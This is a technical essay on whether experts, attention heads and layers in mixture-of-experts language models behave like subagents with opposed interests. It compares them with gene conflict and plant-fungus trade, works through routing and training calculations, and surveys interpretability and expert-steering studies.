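Biologists use models of conflict and trade for things that nobody thinks have goals, which is a serious objection to all these tests. Some theorists set a high bar for subagents. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Richard Ngo has suggested that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning roughly that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. But genes in the same body can be in conflict without being aware of anything.

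The evolutionary biologist David Haig developed the best-known example. Most mammalian genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but some are active only when they come from the father, and others only when they come from the mother. Haig's explanation is that the two kinds of gene have different stakes in a mother's other offspring.

Suppose a mouse pup could take extra nutrients from its mother in the womb. This would raise the pup's own reproductive success by 1 unit but lower the total for her other pups by 3. A gene that the pup got from its mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each of those other pups. On average it gains 1 and loses 1.5, so it does better if the pup doesn't take the extra nutrients. A gene from the father is in the other pups only if they have the same father. If half of them do, the chance falls to one in four, so the gene loses only 0.75 and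 does better if the pup takes the nutrients.

If all the pups had the same father, both genes would lose 1.5 and the conflict would disappear. So the conflict comes from a difference in what helps each gene to spread, not from anything inside the genes.

Experiments on mice fit this account well. The gene *Igf2*, which promotes growth before birth, is active mainly when it comes from the father. Pups that inherit a broken copy from their father are born at about 60% of the normal size, while a broken copy from the mother has little effect. Another gene, *Igf2r*, produces a protein that removes the growth factor made by *Igf2*, and in mice it is active mainly when it comes from the mother. Haig and Chris Graham argued in 1991 that the two genes are on opposite sides of the same conflict. The theory doesn't explain every gene of this kind, but few biologists would reject it just because genes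 have no minds.

Haig's theory also shows how conflict can occur without a bargain. Suppose genes from the father do best when a pup produces 100 units of a growth factor, and genes from the mother do best at 80. Selection favors maternal copies that produce less whenever the total is above 80, and paternal copies that produce more whenever it is below 100. Eventually the mother's copy shuts down and the father's copy produces all 100 units. Haig called this "the loudest voice prevails". Two bargainers would probably have settled between 80 and 100.

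### Trade between plants and fungi

Plants and fungi come closer to bargaining. Many fungi live in plant roots and supply phosphorus from the soil in return for sugars. In the 1990s, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed studying such exchanges as markets, in which the terms depend on supply, demand and the choice of partners.

In 2011, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested this idea with a small relative of alfalfa and several species of fungus. The plants sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and the fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Each side responds to how much the other gives, and each can make the other worse off by giving less.

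The market model doesn't always fit. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum together so that the same fungal network connected their roots. The flax contributed little carbon but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network supplied. The sorghum contributed much more and got little in return, although it grew about as well as usual. Biologists still disagree about how often plants and fungi reward good partners, but none of them thinks the answer depends on whether a fungus understands trade.

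### A payoff without a mind

The biological cases show that a part can have its own payoff without being conscious or representing a goal. Selection favors a version of a gene that leaves more copies of itself, even if this harms the genes from the other parent. A plant and a fungus reproduce separately, so one can leave more descendants while the other leaves fewer. In each case, natural selection shapes a part's behavior according to a quantity that can rise for that part and fall for another. A mind that pursues its own interests is another process that does this.

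This also explains why it matters that training does the adapting. An individual gene, like a thermostat, doesn't adapt. Over many generations, selection changes which versions of the gene are common, and because it acts differently on genes inherited from mothers and from fathers, those genes can end up with opposite effects. Training can likewise give a component a payoff that it doesn't represent, but it gives two components separate payoffs only if it treats them differently in the relevant way.

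Most genes in a body are in much the same position as the experts in a network. Each of a parent's two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so a gene usually spreads best by helping the whole body to reproduce. One exception is a stretch of mouse DNA called the *t* haplotype. Males that carry it can pass it on to more than 90% of their offspring instead of half, so it spreads even though it often kills or sterilizes mice that inherit two copies. Biologists identified this as a conflict by finding the particular advantage that the DNA gains at the expense of other genes, not by inferring it from the fact that a body has many genes.

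People who look for subagents in neural networks are therefore partly right. Models of conflict apply to *Igf2* even though it, like an expert, has no consciousness, plans or stored description of a goal. They could also apply to two groups of weights anywhere in a network if training strengthened one group for doing something that made the other less successful.

Anyone who claims that a model's parts have different payoffs has to identify the process that creates the difference. This is easy for the actor and the critic, because engineers wrote a separate objective for each. It is much harder for experts that all learn from the shared loss. The most plausible candidate is the router, since an expert normally learns only from the tokens that the router sends it, and an expert that received more tokens might improve while leaving the other experts worse off.

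## How a routed expert is selected and trained

Whether the router gives experts separate payoffs depends on how the layer picks experts for a token and how training then corrects them. Both calculations are short enough to do by hand.

### One token through a layer

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. The router stores one vector of weights per expert. To score an expert, it multiplies that expert's vector by the token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Say the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

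The layer keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights with the softmax function, which raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Expert 1 gets a weight of 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and expert 2 gets 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 get a weight of zero and don't run. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) used this procedure with random noise added to the scores, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes it as the foundation for much of the later work. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) reports that recent models usually apply softmax to all the scores before choosing experts, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24 here, but the same two experts would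 run.

Each chosen expert then computes its output from the token's vector. A real output contains thousands of numbers, but this example follows only one. If expert 1 returns 4 at that position and expert 2 returns 8, the layer adds 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 8, or about 5.08, to the matching number in the residual stream.

### The correction on the way back

After the network makes its prediction, the training algorithm works backward from the loss. For each number in the residual stream, it calculates how fast the loss would change if that number changed. Suppose this slope is 1 for the number we are following, so that lowering it from 5.08 by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.01. The slope accounts for everything later layers do with the number, and it is the same for both experts.

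Expert 1's output has a weight of 0.73 in the blend, so the slope for its output of 4 is 0.73. The slope for expert 2's output of 8 is 0.27. Training therefore pushes both outputs down, expert 1's harder. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) derives the same rule for a simplified layer with any number of experts: the correction to each expert's output is its weight times one shared error. Experts 3 and 4 have a weight of zero, so they get no correction from this token.

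The router gets a correction too. For each expert that ran, the slope for its score is

weight × shared slope × (expert's output − blend)

This is 0.73 × 1 × (4 − 5.08), or −0.79, for expert 1 and 0.27 × 1 × (8 − 5.08), or +0.79, for expert 2. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so expert 1's score goes up and expert 2's goes down. The slope of 1 means that a lower combined output would have reduced the loss, and expert 1's output is the lower of the two. With a slope of −1, the router would have shifted toward expert 2 instead.

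*VER* (2025), a paper on vision for robots, describes this as a comparison between the current blend and each expert that ran. The calculation leaves out the experts that did not run, so even if Expert 3 would have returned exactly the right number, the router's update from this token would not reflect that.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, noticed a further link between the two corrections. The change to an expert's vector in the router and the change to the weights with which the expert reads its input are both multiples of the token's vector, so the vector and the weights build up from the same tokens over training. In three published models, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the chosen expert. Ahrac and colleagues then trained a billion-parameter model that replaced the learned router with a running average of the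 tokens each expert had received. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.40, only slightly higher than the 15.01 with a learned router. A router therefore works largely by matching a new token to the expert whose past tokens it most resembles.

### What an expert lacks

An expert doesn't receive the outputs of the other experts in its layer. Expert 1 takes in the token's vector, and its output is the same whether or not expert 2 runs. The layer combines the outputs only by adding them up afterward. During training, expert 2's output affects expert 1's correction, because the shared slope depends on the combined output. But expert 1 can't adjust its output for a given token to what expert 2 is doing or is likely to do next, as bargaining would require.

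An expert also processes each token separately and keeps no memory from one to the next. Its weights are a kind of record of its training, but they don't change when people use the model. Expert 1 therefore couldn't give way on one token in return for better treatment on a later one, because it couldn't store a record of the deal.

Finally, an expert normally doesn't influence whether it is called. The router calculates its scores before any expert runs, and a selected expert has no mechanism for declining. Even with the Expert Choice method, a ranking of the router's scores determines which tokens the experts "select".

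In a few designs, the selection depends more directly on the experts' own responses. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) removes the router. As *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) explains, every expert performs the first step of its calculation, and the layer continues only with the experts that respond most strongly. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also removes the ranking, so each expert runs whenever its response passes a learned threshold.

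An expert's own weights then help determine whether it runs, but this is a very limited kind of influence. The strength of the expert's response is still calculated from one token, and training adjusts that calculation to lower the shared loss. If running an expert on some kind of token makes the predictions worse, training weakens its response to those tokens, and no other signal rewards it for running.

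### What "competition" meant in 1990

Experts have been described as competing since the first papers on mixtures of experts, in which each expert was a small but complete network. In 1990, Jacobs and Jordan wrote in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that the experts "compete to learn the training patterns" while a gating network mediates.

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) contrasts two ways of training experts. The first uses the error of their blended output. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal weights return 12 and 4. The blend is 8, so training pushes both experts up, even though 12 is already too high. Jacobs and colleagues called this cooperation, because each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave. Their alternative, which they called competition, was to compare each expert with the right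 answer separately and average the squared errors, so that the 12 moves down and the 4 moves up. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton also prefers competition, because training on the blend can move an expert away from the target.

With separate errors, the gating network also learns to favor whichever expert does better than average. The squared errors here are 4 and 36, which average 20, so the expert that returned 12 gains weight on similar cases. Eventually, each case tends to go to a single expert.

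In modern language models, a mixture-of-experts layer blends its experts' outputs before passing them on. The only error comes from the prediction at the end of the network, so no expert has a separate error of its own. By the 1991 definitions, these experts cooperate.

Even the original competition had a single objective. Jacobs and Jordan trained the whole system to raise the probability it gave to the right answer. With two experts and a variance of 1, they maximized the logarithm of

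L = g₁e^(−d₁/2) + g₂e^(−d₂/2)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the weights from the gating network, and d₁ and d₂ are the experts' squared errors. Suppose the weights are equal and the squared errors are 0.2 and 2. The two exponentials are then 0.905 and 0.368. Expert 1's share is 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.368) = 0.71, and expert 2's is 0.29.

Training uses these shares in two ways. It moves the gating weights from 0.5 and 0.5 toward 0.71 and 0.29, and it corrects each expert in proportion to its error times its share. The errors are the square roots of 0.2 and 2, or 0.45 and 1.41, so the corrections are 0.32 and 0.41. Here the expert with the worse answer gets the larger correction. If its squared error had been 9, its share would have been about 0.01 and its correction only 0.04. Training would then have barely changed it on this pattern, and it could specialize in others.

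If expert 2's squared error drops from 2 to 1, L rises from 0.64 to 0.76 and expert 1's share falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Expert 1 is trained to increase L rather than its own share, so the change counts as an improvement for both experts.

Each of Jacobs and Jordan's experts gets a correction proportional to its share, s, times its error. An expert trained to increase its own share would instead get a correction proportional to s(1 − s) times its error. On a pattern where an expert already has a 99% share, the actual multiplier is 0.99, but the alternative would be about 0.01 because the share could hardly grow. Jacobs and Jordan's experts therefore continue to improve on patterns where no other expert has a comparable share.

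The system could benefit when some experts lost the competition. In the 1991 experiments, which used four or eight experts to tell vowels apart, all but two or three experts ended up with almost no weight on any case. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested a similar system on recordings of new speakers. When it was given only the two main frequencies of each vowel, its error rate was 15.1%, compared with 23.3% for a single network. They thought this was partly because so many experts went almost unused, which left fewer parameters to overfit the training data.

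### An auction in which nobody gains

Idle experts in a large language model take up memory on expensive chips, and their weights don't get enough training. Overloaded experts cause delays, since the layer can't finish until the slowest expert does. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to spread tokens more evenly, and some of their methods sound a lot like a market.

The clearest example is an auction. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, gave every expert the same number of tokens during training, choosing the assignment with the highest total affinity. Affinity is their term for the score between a token and an expert. Suppose there are two tokens, and each expert can take one:

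| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 10 | 8 |
| Token B | 9 | 4 |

Tokens A and B both score higher with expert 1. Sending A to expert 1 and B to expert 2 gives a total of 10 + 4, or 14. Sending B to expert 1 and A to expert 2 gives 9 + 8, or 17, which is better because moving to expert 2 lowers A's score less than B's.

Putting a price on expert 1 produces this assignment automatically. If the price is above 2, expert 1's net value for token A is below 8, so expert 2 is better for A. If the price is below 5, expert 1's net value for token B is still above 4, so expert 1 is better for B. At any price between 2 and 5, picking the best expert for each token therefore gives the highest total.

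Lewis and colleagues used Dimitri Bertsekas's auction method, which finds suitable prices through rounds of bidding. In their code, the experts bid for the tokens. Token A is worth 1 more than token B to expert 1, which bids 1 for A. A is worth 4 more than B to expert 2, which bids 4 and gets it. (Each bid also includes a tiny extra amount to break ties.) At a price of 4, A is worth only 6 to expert 1, which bids for B instead. Every token then has a bidder, so the auction ends with the best assignment.

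The code returns a list of which tokens go to which expert and discards the prices. The experts have no budgets, and the next auction starts with every price at zero, so an expert is no better off for winning a token at a low price than at a high one. In a real auction, a bidder who values a painting at 8 and buys it for 4 is better off by 4, and the seller has 4 to spend.

The layer calculates each expert's affinity from the token's vector and a vector for that expert, and training raises the affinity if using that expert improved the prediction. Experts don't set their own affinities, so they can't understate them the way a bidder at an auction might understate how much a painting is worth to them.

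The auction isn't necessary, because an older method, the Hungarian algorithm, solves the same assignment problem without bids. Lewis and colleagues chose the auction because it is easier to run in parallel on graphics chips. After training, they sent each token to its highest-scoring expert instead, so both A and B would go to expert 1. They dropped the auction because a balanced assignment depends on every token in the text, including later ones that the model is supposed to predict. Researchers have also built auctions among learners that collect their own rewards, where the winner benefits from a low price, but a BASE layer has no such rewards.

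### Prices without bids

DeepSeek developed a simpler method that adjusts the scores directly. Each expert has a number called a bias, which the layer adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to run. After each batch of training text, the algorithm raises the bias of every underused expert by a small amount, such as 0.001, and lowers the bias of every overused one by the same amount. DeepSeek used this method to train its V3 and V4 models, according to Han and Zhong.

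The token from before has scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If expert 2's bias has fallen to −0.6 and expert 3's has risen to 0.6, their adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so expert 3 runs instead of expert 2. The bias affects only this choice, and the blend weights still come from the original scores. Experts 1 and 3 have original scores of 2 and 0, so their weights are now 0.88 and 0.12.

A bias works like a price with the sign reversed. Han and Zhong show that DeepSeek's rule is a quick, approximate way to solve the assignment problem that the auction solves. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes biases using linear-programming duality, which pairs the problem of finding the best allocation with the problem of finding the right prices.

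In the example with tokens A and B, a price of p on expert 1 is the same as a bias of −p. The second problem is to choose p to make this quantity as small as possible:

max(10 − p, 8) + max(9 − p, 4) + p

The first two terms are each token's highest affinity after the price is subtracted from its affinity for expert 1, and the last adds back the price of expert 1's one place. The sum is 10 + 9 + 0 = 19 with no price, 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 at a price of 3, and 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 at a price of 6. The minimum is 17, which by duality equals the total affinity of the best assignment.

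The minimum is the same for every price from 2 to 5. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that the best assignment is almost always unique, but that a range of biases can produce it. In a real market, a buyer and a seller would haggle over that range, since the buyer wants to pay 2 and the seller wants to get 5. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the choice of price within the range doesn't matter, because the assignment is the same and nobody receives the price.

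Kimi K3 calculates its biases from the scores instead of adjusting them in small steps. It runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so with a perfectly even load, each expert would receive one token in 56. The method measures how far each token was from being routed to a given expert, then sets the bias so that about one in 56 would be. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) uses the language of markets, describing an overused expert's "price" as going up. A market is useful partly because buyers and sellers know things about their own needs that nobody else does, but here an algorithm sets the prices using scores the router has already computed.

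### Whether a share of the tokens is a payoff

The best argument for treating experts as rivals is that an early lead tends to grow. Shazeer and colleagues found that the gating network tended to settle on the same few experts. Those experts trained faster, so the network selected them even more often. This is known as routing collapse. *Robust Experts* (2025) attributes the initial lead to random starting weights and random batches of data, which favor some experts before training has made any of them better.

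Each token is routed to a fixed number of experts, so selecting one expert excludes another. One expert's share of the tokens can therefore rise while another's falls, and an expert's share affects what it learns. This looks a lot like the separate payoffs of genes.

But a payoff has to shape what a part does, as selection shaped *Igf2*. Token share would be such a payoff only if training changed experts in ways that won them more tokens, whether or not this improved the predictions.

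In a standard layer, the corrections to an expert can't train it to get a larger share of tokens. The router's scores depend only on the token's vector and the router's own weights, so if training changed every weight in expert 1, the router would still send it the same tokens on that pass. The slope of the expert's token share with respect to its own weights is therefore exactly zero. Token share determines which tokens an expert learns from, and the correction from each token is the expert's weight in the blend times the shared slope, which points toward a lower loss.

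An expert can indirectly gain tokens that would have gone to another. If it gets better at some kind of token, the router may later raise that expert's score for similar ones. But by the router's formula, an expert gains weight only where moving the blend toward its output would lower the loss, so it gets more tokens by helping the network predict them. The *t* haplotype, by contrast, spreads even though it harms the mice that carry it.

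Routing collapse is the hardest case for this answer, because there a high token share does go with worse predictions. An expert favored early by chance can keep receiving tokens that a neglected one would have handled better with some practice. The neglected expert gets no corrections from tokens it doesn't receive, and the router gets no signal about how well it would have handled them. The imbalance reinforces itself, much as a river channel slightly deeper than its neighbors carries more water, which cuts it deeper still. The favored expert does nothing to keep the other out, and training doesn't reward it for the other's failure.

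*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces load imbalance to two experts and a single equation. Softmax scores and positive feedback are enough to produce a sudden shift to a lopsided load, without any difference in the experts' objectives. Xu and colleagues explain why such a state can last. When an expert's probability is close to zero, so are the router's adjustments to it, even if they are in the right direction. In one of their two-expert cases, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the starting probability, so an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%.

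Balancing losses make the training objective depend on how tokens are divided among the experts. The standard version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average probability from the router, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four equally busy experts, this comes to 1. If one expert has 70% of the tokens, the others have 10% each, and the average probabilities match those shares, it comes to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03), or 2.08. Developers multiply the result by a small constant and add it to the loss.

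This term applies the same rule to every expert, lowering the scores of the busiest relative to the others. It doesn't reward an expert for having more tokens. Ahrac and colleagues show that its corrections go to the router's vectors, including those of experts that the token didn't use. The corrections can also pass back into earlier layers, but they don't reach the experts in the same layer, because those experts' outputs don't affect how the router has just divided the tokens. DeepSeek's biases are even further removed from the experts, because training treats them as constants when it calculates the corrections.

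*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a strong balancing term can harm the main task when it works against specialization. Ahrac and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with a balancing loss and one with biases. The average similarity between the router's vectors for different experts was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The more alike these vectors are, the less the scores distinguish one expert from another. The trade-off is between two goals, balance and good predictions, rather than between experts, and developers chose how to weight those goals in a single total.

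A different training process could give experts separate payoffs, although they would still have no way to make or refuse an offer. Suppose developers regularly replaced the least-used experts with copies of the most-used ones, including their router vectors. Token share would then determine which weights survived. A router vector that scored highly on almost every token could spread through the layer even if the predictions got worse, much as the *t* haplotype spreads through mice.

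## What experts and attention heads have been found to do

Early studies disagreed about whether routed experts specialize in fields such as law or medicine. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) describes two of them. The developers of Mixtral, an early open model, found no clear experts for particular fields and thought that syntax influenced the choice of expert more than subject did. The developers of OLMoE, a later open model, found experts for scientific writing and for code. More recent studies have looked at how individual experts affect the model's predictions.

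### Narrow jobs

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) first studied neurons, the individual numbers that an expert computes on the way to its output. In 12 models, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of code, from a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough. The classifiers did worse on dense models, even one that used seven times as many parameters per token.

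They then labeled whole experts in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which that expert changed the residual stream most, then described in one sentence what the expert did. A second language model used the description to pick out other passages on which the expert was active. Most experts scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

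The experts' functions were narrow. One expert in OLMoE makes closing brackets more likely in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another helps complete chemical names after fragments such as "amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 128 experts per layer, responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences that should activate a particular expert. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 experts from OLMoE with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to predicting the target word. This is a weak result by itself, since OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer. But the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences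 written for other experts.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a similar pattern without choosing the categories in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, each feature's strength is also a sum of contributions from the experts, plus a constant. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top expert for a token had 23% of the router's weight on average, but the main contributor to a feature supplied 51% of that feature's strength. One expert dealt mainly with Java and another with web page code. Geometry and arithmetic also had different experts.

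Texts from the same field rely on many of the same neurons in these models, but those neurons are spread over many experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran six models on nine groups of texts, including medicine, mathematics and code. For each group, they picked the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples from different groups shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for neurons picked at random.

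Zhou and colleagues then located the neurons specific to each group. On average, between 13% and 23% of the experts had more than their share, and these experts held 66–83% of the group's neurons. Routers tended to select the same experts more often for that kind of text. But the experts also contained neurons for other fields, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A router can select an expert more often for medical text even if that expert also handles other fields, and what a model has learned about medicine is spread across more than one expert.

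*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the router sends tokens with similar vectors to similar experts, whether or not the tokens belong to the same field. It also describes "committee experts" that serve many fields. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) proposes looking at a token's whole route through the layers instead of at single experts. In one open model, "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word *grasa* (fat) took the same route through the middle layers.

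These accounts differ about how to describe specialization, but an expert learns a specialty of any size from the shared loss.

### Removing experts and trying others

An expert may be active on a kind of text without affecting the predictions much, so some researchers remove or alter experts to see what changes. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small model with 8,192 tiny experts. Because each expert detects one pattern in the token's vector and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, they could read off which words it promotes. About 15% were clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier" and another for European capitals. About 65% mixed several themes.

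When Ternovtsii and Bilak removed one expert while the model was completing "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. Blocking one expert for time words made those words 34% less likely, and blocking one for places made place words 23% less likely. Blocking the experts they had chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely used those experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, probably because the router picks only a few of the 1,024 experts in each layer and so was rarely using the blocked one.

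An expert can affect a token without being the one that would have helped most. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choice for each token in correct solutions to hard math problems with 32 other sets of experts that would have used the same amount of compute. They recorded how much probability each set gave to the next token.

In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for 79% of tokens, because nearly every set gave the right token a high probability. Yoon and colleagues call another 7% of tokens "fragile", meaning that the alternative sets gave the right token an average probability of 50% or less. For these tokens, the router's set gave it 40%, and the best set gave it 61%. Some of this gap comes from picking the best of 33 sets after seeing the results. But the router's set was the best on only 0.8% of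 fragile tokens, compared with 3% for a random pick from the 33. It was in the top ten on 37% of them, compared with 30% for a random pick.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that experts compete for tokens. If experts wanted to be used and could bid for tokens, the ones that could do better on a fragile token would have a reason to bid for it. In these models they stay idle, and ordinary training never measures how well they would have done. Yoon and colleagues measured this by running the alternatives. They then retrained only the last layer's router on the results and got slightly better scores on math competitions.

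### How attention heads add up

Attention heads have no router, since every head in a layer runs on every token. Their effects are easiest to follow at the end of the network, where the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Raising a token's logit makes that token more probable.

Because the residual stream is a running total, a token's logit is also a sum, with a positive or negative term for each component. (The model rescales the total before calculating the logits, so the terms are only approximately independent of one another.)

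Some attention heads mostly lower logits. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Other heads often raise the probability of a word by copying it from earlier in the text. When such a word is already a likely prediction, this head lowers its logit.

Heads like this are the best candidates for components with opposed interests, since one raises the same logit that the other lowers. But suppose a text leaves only two possible next words, "tea" and "coffee". One head adds 3 to the logit of "tea", and a later head subtracts 2. In such texts, "tea" comes next 73% of the time.

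With the first head alone, "tea" is ahead by 3. This gives it a probability of 95%, which is far too high, and the average loss is 0.86. The second head's negative term corrects this overshoot by cutting the lead to 1, which lowers the probability to 73% and the average loss to 0.58.

Training also pushes both heads in the same direction. The loss depends only on the total, so a small change in either head's term affects the loss equally. When the total is 3, the slope of the loss is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22, and training lowers both terms. If the second head subtracted 3 instead of 2, the total would be 0, the slope would be 0.50 − 0.73 = −0.23, and training would raise both terms. In each case, training moves the total toward the value that minimizes the loss. It doesn't reward the first head for promoting "tea" or the second for suppressing it.

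Training could also have fixed the overshoot by weakening the first head. But adding 3 may be right in many other texts, and a second head that acts only where 3 is too much can fix the overshoot without changing those predictions.

### How opposition develops

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced a case like this through training in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages. The study used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but heads that copy names can make "John" more likely because it occurs twice.

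Early in training, after 2,000 steps, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 32% of the sentences, below the 50% expected by chance. Its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout this period. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the copying heads with an average from other sentences, the model's preference for the right name improved.

The head that lowers the repeated name's score in the finished model had hardly developed at that stage. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted its final weights into the early model, and did the same in two larger models. This change alone produced 35–68% of the improvement that came with the rest of training. The two kinds of head had opposite effects on "John", but the later one can be explained without rivalry, because copying made some predictions worse and a head that corrected them lowered the loss.

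A whole layer can also partly cancel what the previous one added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2 on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite. If the vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added.

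The design alone didn't produce this pattern, which was absent from one model 5% of the way through training but had appeared by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues describe the layers as proposing features and rejecting the inappropriate ones. All the layers learned this under a single loss, as the two heads did in the tea example, even though the metaphor suggests a negotiation. Opposed contributions are therefore not enough to show opposed interests. For the interests to be opposed, training would have to strengthen one component for raising a word's logit even where this made the predictions worse.

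### When a head goes missing

When researchers remove an attention head, other components often seem to compensate, and the prediction suffers less than expected. This effect, called self-repair, can look as if the network has backups that notice when a head is missing and take over.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose one head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Together they add 6. If someone removes the head, the later component has nothing to subtract from, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 10. The difference of 4 looks like a repair, but the later component is following the same rule as before.

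Ahmad and colleagues tested whether a component acts as an emergency backup for the main component or follows a fixed rule, using four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They set the main component's signal to several strengths rather than only removing it. As that signal weakens, a backup should do nothing at first and then respond, whereas the response of a component with a fixed rule should change linearly.

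Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the range or less. The opposition was already present in the undamaged model, which counts against the idea that these components are protecting the right answer. A component with that aim would have no reason to work against the answer when nothing was wrong.

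The explanation may not cover every case. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could influence followed the rule. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from a Pythia model one at a time. These heads retrieved information from earlier in the text. Copy suppression faded almost to nothing as they were removed, which fits the idea of released opposition, but the response of the backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections to the backup heads didn't reproduce this growth, so at least part of it depends on a less direct route through the network, though an indirect response can still follow a fixed rule.

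### Switching a behavior on

Changing the router's choices can change what a model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes colons. A colon in computer code often comes before a data type, such as "int" for whole numbers, while a colon in a clock time comes before digits. For colons in code, the researchers raised the router's scores for the experts that usually process clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. When they favored random experts instead, the share was 2%.

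The same method worked less well for topics. Athmaram and colleagues found the experts used most for Chinese religious words, then favored them while the model continued neutral English sentences. English religious words became about seven times as likely as when random experts were favored, but their combined probability was still under 1%, and the text hardly changed. The effect may have been larger for digits because each digit makes another more likely. Favoring the clock-time experts for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

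Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, give the strongest evidence that some experts specialize in whole fields. In each of ten models, they picked the expert with the best combination of activity on math questions and preference for the most important tokens in them. Tripling the router's weight for that expert improved the math scores of all ten models, by 3% to 45%. They conclude that every model has at least one math expert. But an expert that handled only equations could pass the same test, so the result is compatible with experts having the narrow jobs that Herbst and colleagues describe.

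Other interventions affect something closer to behavior. If a user supplies a document saying that Google developed the iPod and asks who did, a model can answer from the document or from its training. Fayyaz and colleagues call an answer from the document faithful. To find experts associated with faithful answers, they gave models the same questions with and without a document containing the answer, and compared how often each expert ran. They then favored the experts that ran more often with the document and suppressed those that ran more often without it.

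This made Qwen3-30B-A3B more faithful on all five tests. When documents contradicted one another, the share of answers that acknowledged the contradiction rose from 28% to 45%. When a document contained altered facts, the share of answers that followed it rose from 52% to 57%. Accuracy on an ordinary reading test stayed at 95%. However, the method lowered OLMoE's score on one of the five tests from 97% to 94%.

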